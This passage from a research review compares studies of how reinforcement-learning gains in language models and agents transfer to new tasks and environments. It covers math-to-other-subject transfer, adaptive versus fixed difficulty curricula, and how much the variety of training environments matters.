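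The second study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), tested transfer to less similar tasks. It trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing. The model's score rose by 17.5 points, or seven more tasks solved, on 40 tasks from the same collection that it had not trained on, and by 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. Although the training set contained no software engineering, the model improved by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real code, and by 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. It also ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of its code-repair attempts, up from 37.5 percent before training. Checking finished work is useful in both office tasks and code repair, so one would expect that habit to transfer.

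However, this model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, and the study does not separate the effect of that stage from that of reinforcement learning. The 9.6-point gain was on Toolathlon, which inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools. The study also included only one full training run.

The customer-support model carried over 55 percent of its gain and the office model 31 percent, compared with 8 percent across Xi and colleagues' 7B experiments. Gains outside the training environment differed less, averaging 6.2 and 5.4 points for the first two models and 3.4 for the 7B models. The bigger difference was inside the training environment, where the smaller 7B models gained over 40 points. They could barely use some of these environments at first, so they had a lot of environment-specific procedure to learn. No study here varied model size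 across a wide range while keeping the tasks fixed, and there was almost no difference between Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models.

Results from other agent studies are mixed. In *State2State* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, transferred only weakly to ALFWorld. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports some of the strongest transfer in this literature. A 35-billion-parameter model trained only on command-line data improved by 14.2 points in that domain, and by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points in software engineering, web search and tool use. But this model predicts how environments will respond to someone else's actions rather than acting in them itself, so the four domains differed in subject but not in the form of the task.

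### From mathematics to other subjects

Many more studies look at problems that end in a single answer, where an unfamiliar interface can't explain a failure. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 tests of mathematics, coding, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

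These averages are rough. Twelve of the 18 models got worse on subjects they weren't trained on, but eight also got worse on the subjects they were trained on. One model's score on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, jumped from 0.5 to 76.8 percent, which suggests that the earlier version wasn't answering in a form the test accepted. Three of the 18 models, including that one, come from a project in which the model writes its own training tasks, so the comparison isn't limited to fixed environments.

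In the more useful controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, with 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.13 points in mathematics and fell by 1.81 points elsewhere. Its score rose from 17.5 to 20.3 percent on the LiveCodeBench coding test but dropped from 52.0 to 44.7 percent on a finance test. The copy trained on coding fell from 74.7 to 70.0 percent on grade-school mathematics. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved slightly in mathematics but got worse at the subjects it was trained on.

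Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by similarity of reasoning. They had one model solve a sample of the test problems and another label each step as planning, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in two subjects, P and Q, with the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical:

J(P, Q) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy subjects, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy subjects. The first value is the lowest, which fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on code didn't help with mathematics. Three pairs of subjects are also too few to establish a rule.

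The rule also seems to depend on the model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. The model's score on a medical exam rose from 20.1 to 53.5 percent, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1 to 39.5, close to the reverse of the first model's pattern. They count this run as further evidence of weak transfer because the gap between the gains inside and outside mathematics was about five points for both models. That describes the gap fairly, but a user who cares about medicine would draw a different conclusion from the two runs.

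### A more optimistic result, and a second look at it

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0 to 55.7. The model also improved on all four tests of other kinds of reasoning, including graduate-level science (42.6 to 57.7) and coding (29.7 to 40.6), and on all four tests that need little reasoning, such as instruction following.

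They sum up transfer in an index. For each group of tests g, they average the relative gains over the tests b in the group,

ΔR_g = mean over b of (R_b,trained − R_b,base) / R_b,base

and divide the result by the same figure for mathematics. An index of 100 would mean that the other tests improved by as large a proportion as the mathematics tests did. For other reasoning, they report 79.6.

Because the index uses relative gains, a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. Scores on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 percent, while the next largest gain was 37 percent. Without ACPBench, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15.

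A follow-up study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the 55-point gain on ACPBench. Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems, and its ACPBench score rose from 54.3 to 66.1. Huan and colleagues had measured the starting score as 10.7, so most of their gain probably came from how the untrained model's answers were collected or marked. On instruction following, Huan and colleagues found a gain of 0.8 points, while Cheng and colleagues found a loss of 6.6. Science and coding scores improved in both studies, but Cheng and colleagues' gains of 4.9 and 5.9 points were about a third and a half of the original size, respectively. Mathematics also improved less, with the AIME 2024 score reaching 33.1.

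Cheng and colleagues then trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on the same problems. On many outside tests, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 while Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6. In graduate-level science, Qwen gained 4.9 points and Gemma lost 2.2. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, gaining at most 4.4 points on any of the four mathematics tests, so it had less to transfer.

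To explain how the same training can help with one task and harm another, Cheng and colleagues treat a model's answer as two choices: first a strategy, then the working. In a simplified mathematical version, reinforcement learning keeps the set S of strategies that the most closely related training problems favour, and drops the rest. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new problem x, the chance of choosing one of them after training is

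π₀(S ∩ M | x) / π₀(S | x)

where π₀ is the untrained model's probability. Suppose the untrained model would try algebra half the time, exhaustive search 30 percent of the time and a diagram 20 percent, and that training favours algebra and search equally. If only search solves the new problem, its chance rises from 30 percent to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5 percent. If only a diagram would do, the chance falls from 20 percent to zero.

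Real models don't discard strategies as cleanly as the theory describes. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts. The theory fits the mixed results, but nobody has yet used it to predict which tasks a given training set will harm.

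### What predicts transfer

The best-supported condition for transfer is that the new task uses a skill the model practised in training. After training in SearchQA, searching with short, specific queries helped in WebShop, and training on mathematics helped with code in several experiments. However, researchers usually identify the shared skill after seeing the scores, which makes the idea easy to confirm. SearchQA and WebShop both involve search, but training in WebShop added only 2.09 points in SearchQA.

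Transfer also depends on the starting model. Training on identical mathematics problems moved Qwen and Gemma in different directions, and training on the same BabyAI tasks made one size of Qwen2.5 worse at WebShop and the other better. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same family.

Rewards also had to track correctness for gains to transfer in the one experiment that tested this. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on synthetic proofs improved other reasoning when the reward depended on a right answer, but not when it was unrelated to correctness. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from exposure to the problems or random drift in the weights. Imitating correct proofs taught the model the training task but didn't improve other reasoning either.

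Huan and colleagues likewise found that imitation damaged unrelated skills far more than reinforcement learning did. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found the same, though both methods produced only limited gains outside mathematics. The difference between the methods may partly reflect short training runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from imitation under a short training schedule, but not under a longer one. By contrast, in the only comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues found that as they trained their model for longer on mathematics, the gap between its gains inside and outside the subject widened and then levelled off.

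Gains may also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on open-ended chat requests, scored by a model of human preferences, improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an automatic checker helped much less with open-ended requests. Hu and colleagues' third model, which improved in mathematics after training on knowledge-heavy subjects, is a weaker example of the same asymmetry.

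Other proposed conditions for transfer are still conjecture. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes good transfer in mathematics, code and science to the abundance of such text in pretraining data, and poor transfer in abstract logic to its scarcity. That is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the pretraining data to test it. The separate effects of action lists, strict validation and sparse feedback are also uncertain, because Xi and colleagues' five environments differ in all three at once and only the action list has had a controlled test.

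## Does adapting tasks to the learner beat a fixed set?

Adapting tasks to the learner beats a fixed set in most direct comparisons, but how much it helps depends on how well the fixed set suits the model. The best evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained the same models in the same environments with adaptive and with fixed difficulty, then tested them in environments not used in training. In other comparisons, either the models were tested only in the training environment or the tasks differed in content as well as difficulty.

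### How the difficulty rises

In Zeng and colleagues' system, each environment has a lowest level in use, ℓ, and a highest, h. Both start at 0. To pose a task, the system picks an environment at random, picks a level at random between ℓ and h, and has the generator write a problem at that level. It then keeps two counts, for the top level only: the number of attempts, b, and the number of correct ones, a. When b reaches a set minimum, the system checks whether

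a / b ≥ 0.9

If so, h goes up by one. Both counts return to zero whether or not the model passes. At most four levels are in use at a time, so once h exceeds 3, the lowest level is ℓ = h − 3. h has no upper limit.

By default, a check needs at least eight times as many attempts as the model makes per problem. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, so the minimum is 128. The following example uses invented scores to show how training might start in one environment.

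| Levels in use | Correct at the top level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 of 128 (95%) | Level 1 is added |
| 0–1 | 109 of 128 (85%) | No change, and the counts restart |
| 0–1 | 118 of 128 (92%) | Level 2 is added |
| 0–2 | 120 of 128 (94%) | Level 3 is added |
| 0–3 | 117 of 128 (91%) | Level 4 is added and level 0 drops out |

In the sorting environment, an array at level d has about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, so each level makes the array about 10 percent longer.

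The rule can raise the level but never lower it. If its attempts are independent, a model that stays at 85 percent has roughly a 4 percent chance of passing any one check, so after enough checks it will move up by luck. The damage is limited because the model has already passed up to three of the four levels in use.

Even at the 90 percent threshold, most groups of 16 attempts at a problem include both correct and wrong answers. Many of the environments also give partial credit. In sorting, an answer of the right length with x of its N numbers in the right place earns (x/N)¹⁰, so an array of ten with two numbers swapped earns 0.11. Because two wrong answers can earn different rewards, the model can still learn from a group with no correct answer.

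### Adaptive and fixed difficulty in the same environments

Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared the adaptive rule with sampling evenly from three fixed ranges of levels: 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. The held-in test had 4,000 new problems spread evenly over levels 0 to 19 of the training environment. The held-out test had the 2,500 problems from 50 other environments.

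With the range 0–1, accuracy on both tests levelled off as the informative problems ran out. With 0–100, the model learned slowly. For sorting, 0–100 is a weak baseline because the answers to its hardest problems were too long for the model to write. By the formula above, level 100 requires an array of about 41,000 numbers, but the model could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Even at one token per number, answers at the top 17 levels would exceed that limit.

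Of the fixed ranges, 0–20 should compete best with adaptive training, because it covers almost exactly the levels in the held-in test. Adaptive training still matched or beat it on held-in problems, and Zeng and colleagues also report that adaptive training had better held-out accuracy than the fixed ranges.

All of these runs used DAPO's dynamic sampling, so the fixed ranges also benefited from filtering, and the adaptive rule still gave some further gain. The fixed runs also had to generate and discard more attempts to fill each batch, so a comparison at equal training steps would, if anything, favour them.

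The second test is more relevant to transfer. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once: the 7-billion-parameter model and three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already had different amounts of reasoning training. For every model, adaptive difficulty gave higher accuracy on the 2,500 held-out problems than a fixed difficulty range of 0–20. Both arms used the same environments and training algorithm, so this is the cleanest evidence that adapting difficulty can help in environments the model has never seen.

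However, the fixed range was again much too wide. The adaptive runs never went past level 12 in 400 steps, so at least 8 of the 21 fixed levels were harder than any level those runs reached. Zeng and colleagues chose 0–20 because it covers every level the adaptive runs reached, and they rightly argue that nobody could tune hundreds of ranges by hand. However, a short adaptive run could find a suitable range for each environment, and a developer could then freeze those ranges for the main run. Zeng and colleagues did not compare this approach with continued adaptation, so we don't know whether the difficulty has to keep changing or only has to be right for each environment.

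The held-out problems were also easy by the environments' own scales, at levels 0 to 4. The fixed range drew only 24 percent of its problems from those levels, while the adaptive rule started at level 0 and climbed slowly. If one draw of 384 problems fills each batch, the rule checks an environment with four levels in use only about every 21 steps, and even a flawless model would climb only about 20 levels in 400 steps. Some of the held-out advantage may therefore come from practising on problems about as hard as the test. Levels aren't comparable across environments, so this is only a possibility, but a held-out test with a wider range of levels would be more convincing.

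### Choosing the tasks or ordering them

An adaptive environment changes both which tasks the model sees and in what order. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order alone in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on fixed ranges of difficulty, with the same number of updates under every schedule. Some schedules went from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some mixed several levels at a time. The baseline drew tasks from all levels at random throughout.

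The tasks were arithmetic word problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Difficulty depended on structural features such as the number of reasoning steps or characters. The models trained on easier levels and were then tested on harder ones, so the test covers new difficulty levels within a familiar environment.

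No schedule reliably beat random order. On word problems with a chain of 11 or more steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 3 percent before training, 27 percent after training in random order and 28 percent after training from easy to hard. At individual levels, one order sometimes led by about five points, but it wasn't always the same one.

Under both orders, the same Llama model went from 4 percent to 94 percent on word problems that add up ten quantities. Order made no difference here, even though it might be expected to matter most when the model starts out unable to solve the harder training problems. Random order includes easy problems from the beginning, and learning from them seems to make the harder ones solvable soon enough.

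Mordig and colleagues set their schedules in advance, so the schedules didn't respond to the model's results. They also compared final accuracy rather than learning speed, which a good order might still improve. But their results suggest that Zeng and colleagues' adaptive rule helps mainly by choosing suitable difficulty levels, with little benefit from raising the difficulty gradually. If so, a fixed set with well-chosen levels should do nearly as well, as the range 0–20 did on held-in problems.

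### The benchmark gains

The main result in Zeng and colleagues' paper is larger but is weaker evidence about adaptivity. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. They trained it in all 400 of their environments for about 1,100 GPU hours, and its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Other researchers had trained the same model on the old problems for a further 3,600 GPU hours, which raised its average by 0.49 points.

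This is good evidence that the new environments were a better use of compute than more training on the old dataset, but the content changed along with the adaptivity. The model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems, while the environments offered hundreds of other kinds of problem and an endless supply of each. A large fixed set of unfamiliar problems might also have produced a gain. Measuring the contribution of adaptivity would require training the same model in the same 400 environments at fixed difficulty and scoring it on the same benchmarks. Adaptivity did help in the closest experiment, which used 256 environments and included this model, but that experiment scored the model on held-out puzzles, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 3.37 points came from adaptivity.

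In a second, more closely controlled comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning. They trained one copy in their environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems, with an otherwise identical set-up. The copy trained in the environments scored about 2 points higher on average.

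DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics, so it is unsurprising that the environments had some advantage on the two of the six benchmarks that test coding and logic. More impressively, they also gave better results on two of the mathematics benchmarks, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and comparable results on the AIME competitions. Program-generated problems that were not designed for any benchmark can evidently compete with a specialised dataset, but it is again unknown whether they would do so at fixed difficulty.

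Zeng and colleagues also argue that their approach is cheaper, since DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. However, their own environments took a great deal of expert labour, and they do not report what it cost.

Both benchmark results come from models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these experiments had 7 billion. A stronger model would master the problems in a low fixed range sooner, which could make adaptive difficulty more valuable. It might also reach the point where a longer array only adds more of the same steps, which would make adaptive difficulty less valuable. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

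### Aiming for tasks the model half solves

Zeng and colleagues' rule needs a hand-written generator with a difficulty setting, which is hard to build for tasks such as booking travel or calling software functions. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second language model to write variations on existing tasks at about the right difficulty. GenEnv is therefore a self-generated environment, but the task writer's reward depends only on the learner's success rate, so the experiment also tests whether matching difficulty helps.

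If the model succeeds on a share p̂ of a batch of variations, the task writer's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak at 50 percent. The task writer then learns to imitate its own earlier tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. It doesn't learn at all from batches with a success rate below 40 or above 60 percent. Within that band the reward varies only between exp(−0.01β) and 1, so unless β is large, the cut-off does most of the selecting.

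A success rate from a few attempts is a noisy guide to difficulty. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the reward will rank two kinds of task in the wrong order. If their true success rates are Δ₁ and Δ₂ away from the 50 percent target, with Δ₁ the smaller, and the model makes n attempts at each, the chance of a mistake is at most

4 exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)² n)

For tasks with true success rates of 50 and 90 percent, this limit on the error rate falls below 5 percent only after 124 attempts at each task. The real error rate is lower because the formula covers the worst case. With eight attempts at each, the limit is above 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

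The targeting worked. The model's success rate on the generated tasks started at 13.8 percent and stayed mostly between 40 and 60 percent later in training. By the sixth pass, the tasks also required answers 49 percent longer, which the study treats as a sign that they were getting harder.

In the most useful control, the same task writer produced new variations on every pass but was never trained. Both versions therefore used fresh tasks from the same kind of source, but only one aimed at a particular difficulty. That version did 12.3 percent better on validation problems from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. This supports the idea that matching difficulty to the learner helps apart from the benefit of fresh tasks, though only on a held-in test.

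The comparisons with fixed data are weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote a fixed set of 1,777 extra tasks, about 3.3 times the size of the original training set. Training with these tasks gave a validation score of 0.438, against 0.458 for the adaptive version, a small margin on a single benchmark. A fixed set from GenEnv's own task writer also did worse than the adaptive version, but that comparison used PPO for the fixed set and GRPO for the adaptive version, so the algorithm could explain some of the difference.

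Guo and colleagues also report that their model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 before training to 53.6 after. Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models gained over 40 points inside fixed environments, so a large gain over an untrained model doesn't show that adaptation caused it.

### Changing the conditions around existing tasks

A task writer that invents new tasks may get their answers wrong. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving an existing environment and its verifier unchanged and adding a software wrapper around them. For example, one task in ALFWorld, a household simulation, is to put a clean mug on the desk. One type of wrapper carries out some actions before the model begins. It might hide the mug in a closed drawer, so the model has to search for it, or wash the mug, so the model only has to place it. Another type changes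 what the model can see or do, for example by cutting the description of the room to two sentences. A third joins two tasks and requires both original verifiers to report success, but Huang and colleagues left it out of the automatic system they used for their main results.

In that system, a designer (a language model) reads five of the model's attempts at a task, looks for a weakness and writes a wrapper to target it. The model makes five new attempts with the wrapper in place. The designer then accepts, rejects or revises the wrapper, for up to five rounds. When told to aim for a success rate between 40 and 60 percent on 100 ALFWorld tasks, the system raised the share of tasks in that band from 6 to 80 percent. Before the wrappers were added, the model always solved or always failed most of the tasks. Adjusting the starting conditions and rules of a fixed pool can therefore give GRPO much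 more signal when the original tasks would give it little.

Wrappers have limits. In the third round of an experiment on software repair, the model already solved about a third of the training tasks on every attempt. The designer tried to make these tasks harder, but each wrapper either left the success rate unchanged or reduced it to zero, and the system accepted none of them. Wrappers can also add unrealistic rules, even when the verifier stays the same. One wrapper discourages the use of sed, a common text-editing command, by secretly damaging the code's indentation whenever the model uses it. The verifier still judges the final code correctly, but the model may learn to avoid a command that works well elsewhere.

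Huang and colleagues report two kinds of result that are easy to confuse. In the first, the model's weights never change. A language model turns the attempts into short written advice, which the software adds to the prompt at test time. On ALFWorld's unseen tasks, the success rate was 60.7 percent with no advice, 61.4 percent with advice from the original environments and 70.4 percent with advice from the wrapped ones. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 5.2 points. Advice from tasks generated by GenEnv gave 61.9 percent, hardly better than advice from the original environments.

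The 9.0-point gain from wrapping is encouraging, but it was the largest on any benchmark. When Huang and colleagues left out one type of ALFWorld task at a time and tested on that type, advice from the wrapped environments beat advice from the original ones by an average of 3.1 points, with results ranging from a 16.4-point gain on cleaning tasks to an 8.7-point loss on heating tasks. These improvements all come from written advice, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning in the wrapped environments would change the model's weights.

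For that, they trained Qwen3-8B-base with GRPO for 150 steps, once in the original environments and once in the wrapped ones.

| Test | Original environments | Wrapped environments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen arrangements | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, unseen arrangements | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| WebShop, success rate | 66.0 | 67.4 |

The wrapped environments did better on three of the four measures, but not on the unseen ALFWorld tasks, where the written advice had shown its largest gain. The ALFWorld percentages match that benchmark's standard test sets of 140 seen and 134 unseen games. If those were the tests, training in the wrapped environments led to nine more successes on the seen games and one fewer on the unseen games. Two equally good models would differ by nine games or more about one time in seven, and Huang and colleagues used only one random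 seed, so the gain is tentative and the loss is negligible. There was also little room for improvement on the unseen games, because training in the original environments already gave a success rate of almost 90 percent.

Even the unseen arrangements are a mild test of transfer. They place objects in combinations not seen in training, but the simulator, commands and types of chore stay the same, so in this report's terms they are new instances. Huang and colleagues did not test the model trained by reinforcement learning in a different environment.

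The two training runs also had the same number of steps but used different amounts of compute overall. On ALFWorld, designing and testing the wrappers used about 228 million tokens, nearly all of them in the model's attempts. Training in the original environments doesn't require this work, so a stricter comparison would extend the run in those environments until it had used as much compute.

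## Does the variety of environments matter more than change within them?

A model that trains in more kinds of environment usually does better in unseen ones. It is less clear whether variety matters more than adapting the difficulty, because most experiments vary only one of the two.

### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test of variety. They trained each of their four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with the same set-up each time, and tested them on the 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. The first collection contained only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a game called EuclidGame. The third added 12 more environments, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the fourth added 240 more.

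For all four models, each larger collection gave higher held-out accuracy. A model trained only on multiplication never ran out of new or harder problems, and each round of sampling drew 384 multiplication problems, compared with an average of 1.5 from each environment in the largest collection. More problems from one generator were therefore no substitute for more kinds of problem. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SCALER* that this is because longer arrays or larger graphs still share a template and a limited set of ways to go wrong, so learning can level off once the model has mastered those patterns.

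The 50 test environments were absent from training, but some closely resemble environments that were included. For example, one test environment is about minimum spanning trees (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network). The largest training collection includes environments on counting such trees and on a version with one-way links, while the collection of 16 has nothing so similar. A larger collection is more likely to contain something similar to any given test, so some of the gain may come from better coverage of the test problems rather than a broader ability to reason. Training without the similar environments would show how much of the gain depends on them.

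Zeng and colleagues also tried only one collection of each size. Multiplication may be an unusually narrow first environment, and a model trained only on a richer puzzle might have transferred better. Every collection used adaptive difficulty, so the experiment shows that variety helps when the difficulty adapts, but not whether variety matters more than adaptive difficulty.

### How far the number of environments matters

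Xu and colleagues extended the count to 2,739 by having a language model convert programming-contest problems into environments where a model must work out a program's output without running any code. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on nested collections of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments and tested them on five outside benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering broader knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy rose with the number of environments for both models. The benchmarks differ from the training environments in subject and format, so close similarity between training and test tasks is less likely to explain the gains here.

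They also compared the full system with Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments and with two fixed sets of mathematics problems.

| Training tasks | Average score, 1.7B model | Average score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| MATH, 7,500 fixed problems | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath-103K, 103,000 fixed problems | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments | 37.80 | 53.52 |
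| SCALER's 2,739 environments | 40.18 | 54.25 |

Models trained with almost seven times as many environments scored only 0.7 to 2.4 points higher, and the two systems also differ in their tasks and in how they adapt the difficulty. These margins depend on how soon SCALER drops an environment that has become too easy or too hard. When Xu and colleagues changed this setting, the smaller model's average fell as low as 38.12, below its average after training on either fixed set. The smaller model also did worse after training in Zeng and colleagues' environments than after training on either set of mathematics problems. This is probably because three of the five benchmarks are mathematical, and a narrow training set that matches the test can beat a broader one that doesn't.

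The benefit of adding environments also seems to diminish. The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that in AgentWorldModel and Agent-World, two systems that train models to use software tools, the first environments helped a great deal and later ones much less.

The number of environments is an imperfect measure of variety. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 50 base environments into composite ones and got results comparable to training on 300 individual environments. In a composite of multiplication and sorting, for instance, the model might have to multiply several pairs of numbers and put the products in order. It has to plan how to use both skills, which neither environment requires by itself. On six benchmarks not used to build the environments, training on the composites raised one 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.2 to 51.3 and another's from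 58.8 to 61.1.

### Which environments transfer best

If the number of environments is a poor guide, developers need to know what makes an environment worth adding. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (the simulated laboratory called ScienceWorld earlier), and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a grid. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

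They propose that two properties predict performance in unseen environments. The first is how much information the model must read at each turn, which they measure as the average number of characters in the state description. The second is how much planning a task requires, which they measure as the average number of turns per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 turns. The last column below averages the changes in their published scores for the three environments not used in the reinforcement learning.

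| Trained in | Characters per state | Turns per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training lowered the average score in every case, but it did so least in SciWorld and Sokoban, which both rated fairly high on both properties. Realism was a poor predictor of harm, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than ALFWorld, a household simulation. Even on SciWorld, whose tasks are similar to ALFWorld's, the model's score fell from 18.0 to 13.0 after training in Sokoban and to 10.0 after training in ALFWorld.

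Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter. Three have almost the same turn count, and many other differences could produce the same ranking. One alternative explanation is that the more a model learns in its training environment, the more it loses elsewhere. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban model for twice as long, until its gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points. It still did better in unseen environments than the models trained in ALFWorld or WebShop, so the amount learned is not the whole explanation.

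Their second experiment is stronger because it changes one property directly. They added irrelevant text to what the model saw in about half the attempts. For example, an ALFWorld room might contain a monitor showing a random shopping page. The task, the permitted actions and the reward stayed the same. They tested this in three of the environments with two starting models, and in all six cases the average score in the unseen environments was 1.2 to 5.3 points higher than after ordinary training.

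Adding the extra text almost eliminated the drop in performance for one of the WebShop models. Its average in the other environments was 18.0 before training, 13.3 after ordinary training and 17.7 after training with the extra text. Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 33 to 43 percent for the other starting model, but its published scores imply 20 to 30 percent. The added text was random and didn't depend on the model's results, so varying what the model sees can help even in a static environment.

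However, the models had already trained in some of the test environments. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so one starting model first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other first learned to imitate attempts from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Only Sokoban was new to both models. Many of the losses therefore partly reflect forgetting. This may help explain why ALFWorld training in this study lowered WebShop scores from 34.4 to 15.2 for the model that had just practised in WebShop, whereas Xi and colleagues found that it raised them by 5.72 points.

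Preparation also protected a model's score only on the tasks it had included. After training on Sokoban, the model that had imitated WebShop attempts lost 11 percent of its WebShop score, while the other model lost 56 percent. Neither preparation had included Sokoban. After training on WebShop, the model prepared by imitation lost 36 percent of its Sokoban score, while the other lost nothing.

### Large collections built by language models

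In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) built about 13,000 environments from coding problems by turning parts of each solution into tools. In one problem, the model must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list it can't see. It can call one tool to get the list's length and the target, another to look up the number at a single position, and a third to submit an answer. The collection has over 80,000 tasks and doesn't change during training.

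They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it with GRPO. In 500 environments kept out of training, the model's success rate rose from 30.1 to 81.0 percent. Du and colleagues call this an in-domain test, but by this report's definitions it tests new environments from a familiar source. On outside benchmarks of tool use, household tasks and reasoning, the average score rose from 42.3 to 49.6. The largest gains were on ALFWorld, which tests household tasks, from 66.8 to 80.8, and on a test of retail customer service, from 41.4 to 54.4. No training environments came from these benchmarks, and coding problems have little in common with customer service or household chores.

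A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 7.7 points in ALFWorld after the same training. In Xi and colleagues' experiments with a model of that size, no single training environment raised ALFWorld scores by more than 4.94 points, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and Du and colleagues tested only 50 ALFWorld games.

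This collection was static, so good transfer doesn't require tasks that keep adapting to the model. It was also large enough to avoid repetition, since 100 steps at 512 tasks per step use about 51,000 tasks, well under the total. Du and colleagues matched the tasks' difficulty to the model once, before training, by keeping only tasks that the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved at most one time in four. They also removed tasks that needed too few tools or too few or too many steps. Without these filters, the average on outside benchmarks rose by 3.9 points instead of 7.3, so choosing suitable tasks evidently helped more than keeping a larger collection.

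Variety alone was not enough, either. When Du and colleagues had the model imitate 10,000 reference solutions from the same kinds of environment, its score in the 500 new environments rose to 65.6 percent, but its average on outside benchmarks fell to 41.3. Imitating successful attempts by a stronger model worked better, raising that average to 47.9. Du and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from having 13,000 of them.

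*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares different kinds of environment. DeepSeek had a language model build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, such as planning a three-day trip under detailed budget rules. For each environment, the language model made a database and tools, wrote a simple task with a program to check the answer, and then made the task harder in several rounds. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. It built and filtered the tasks before the training run, so they were static for the model that trained on them.

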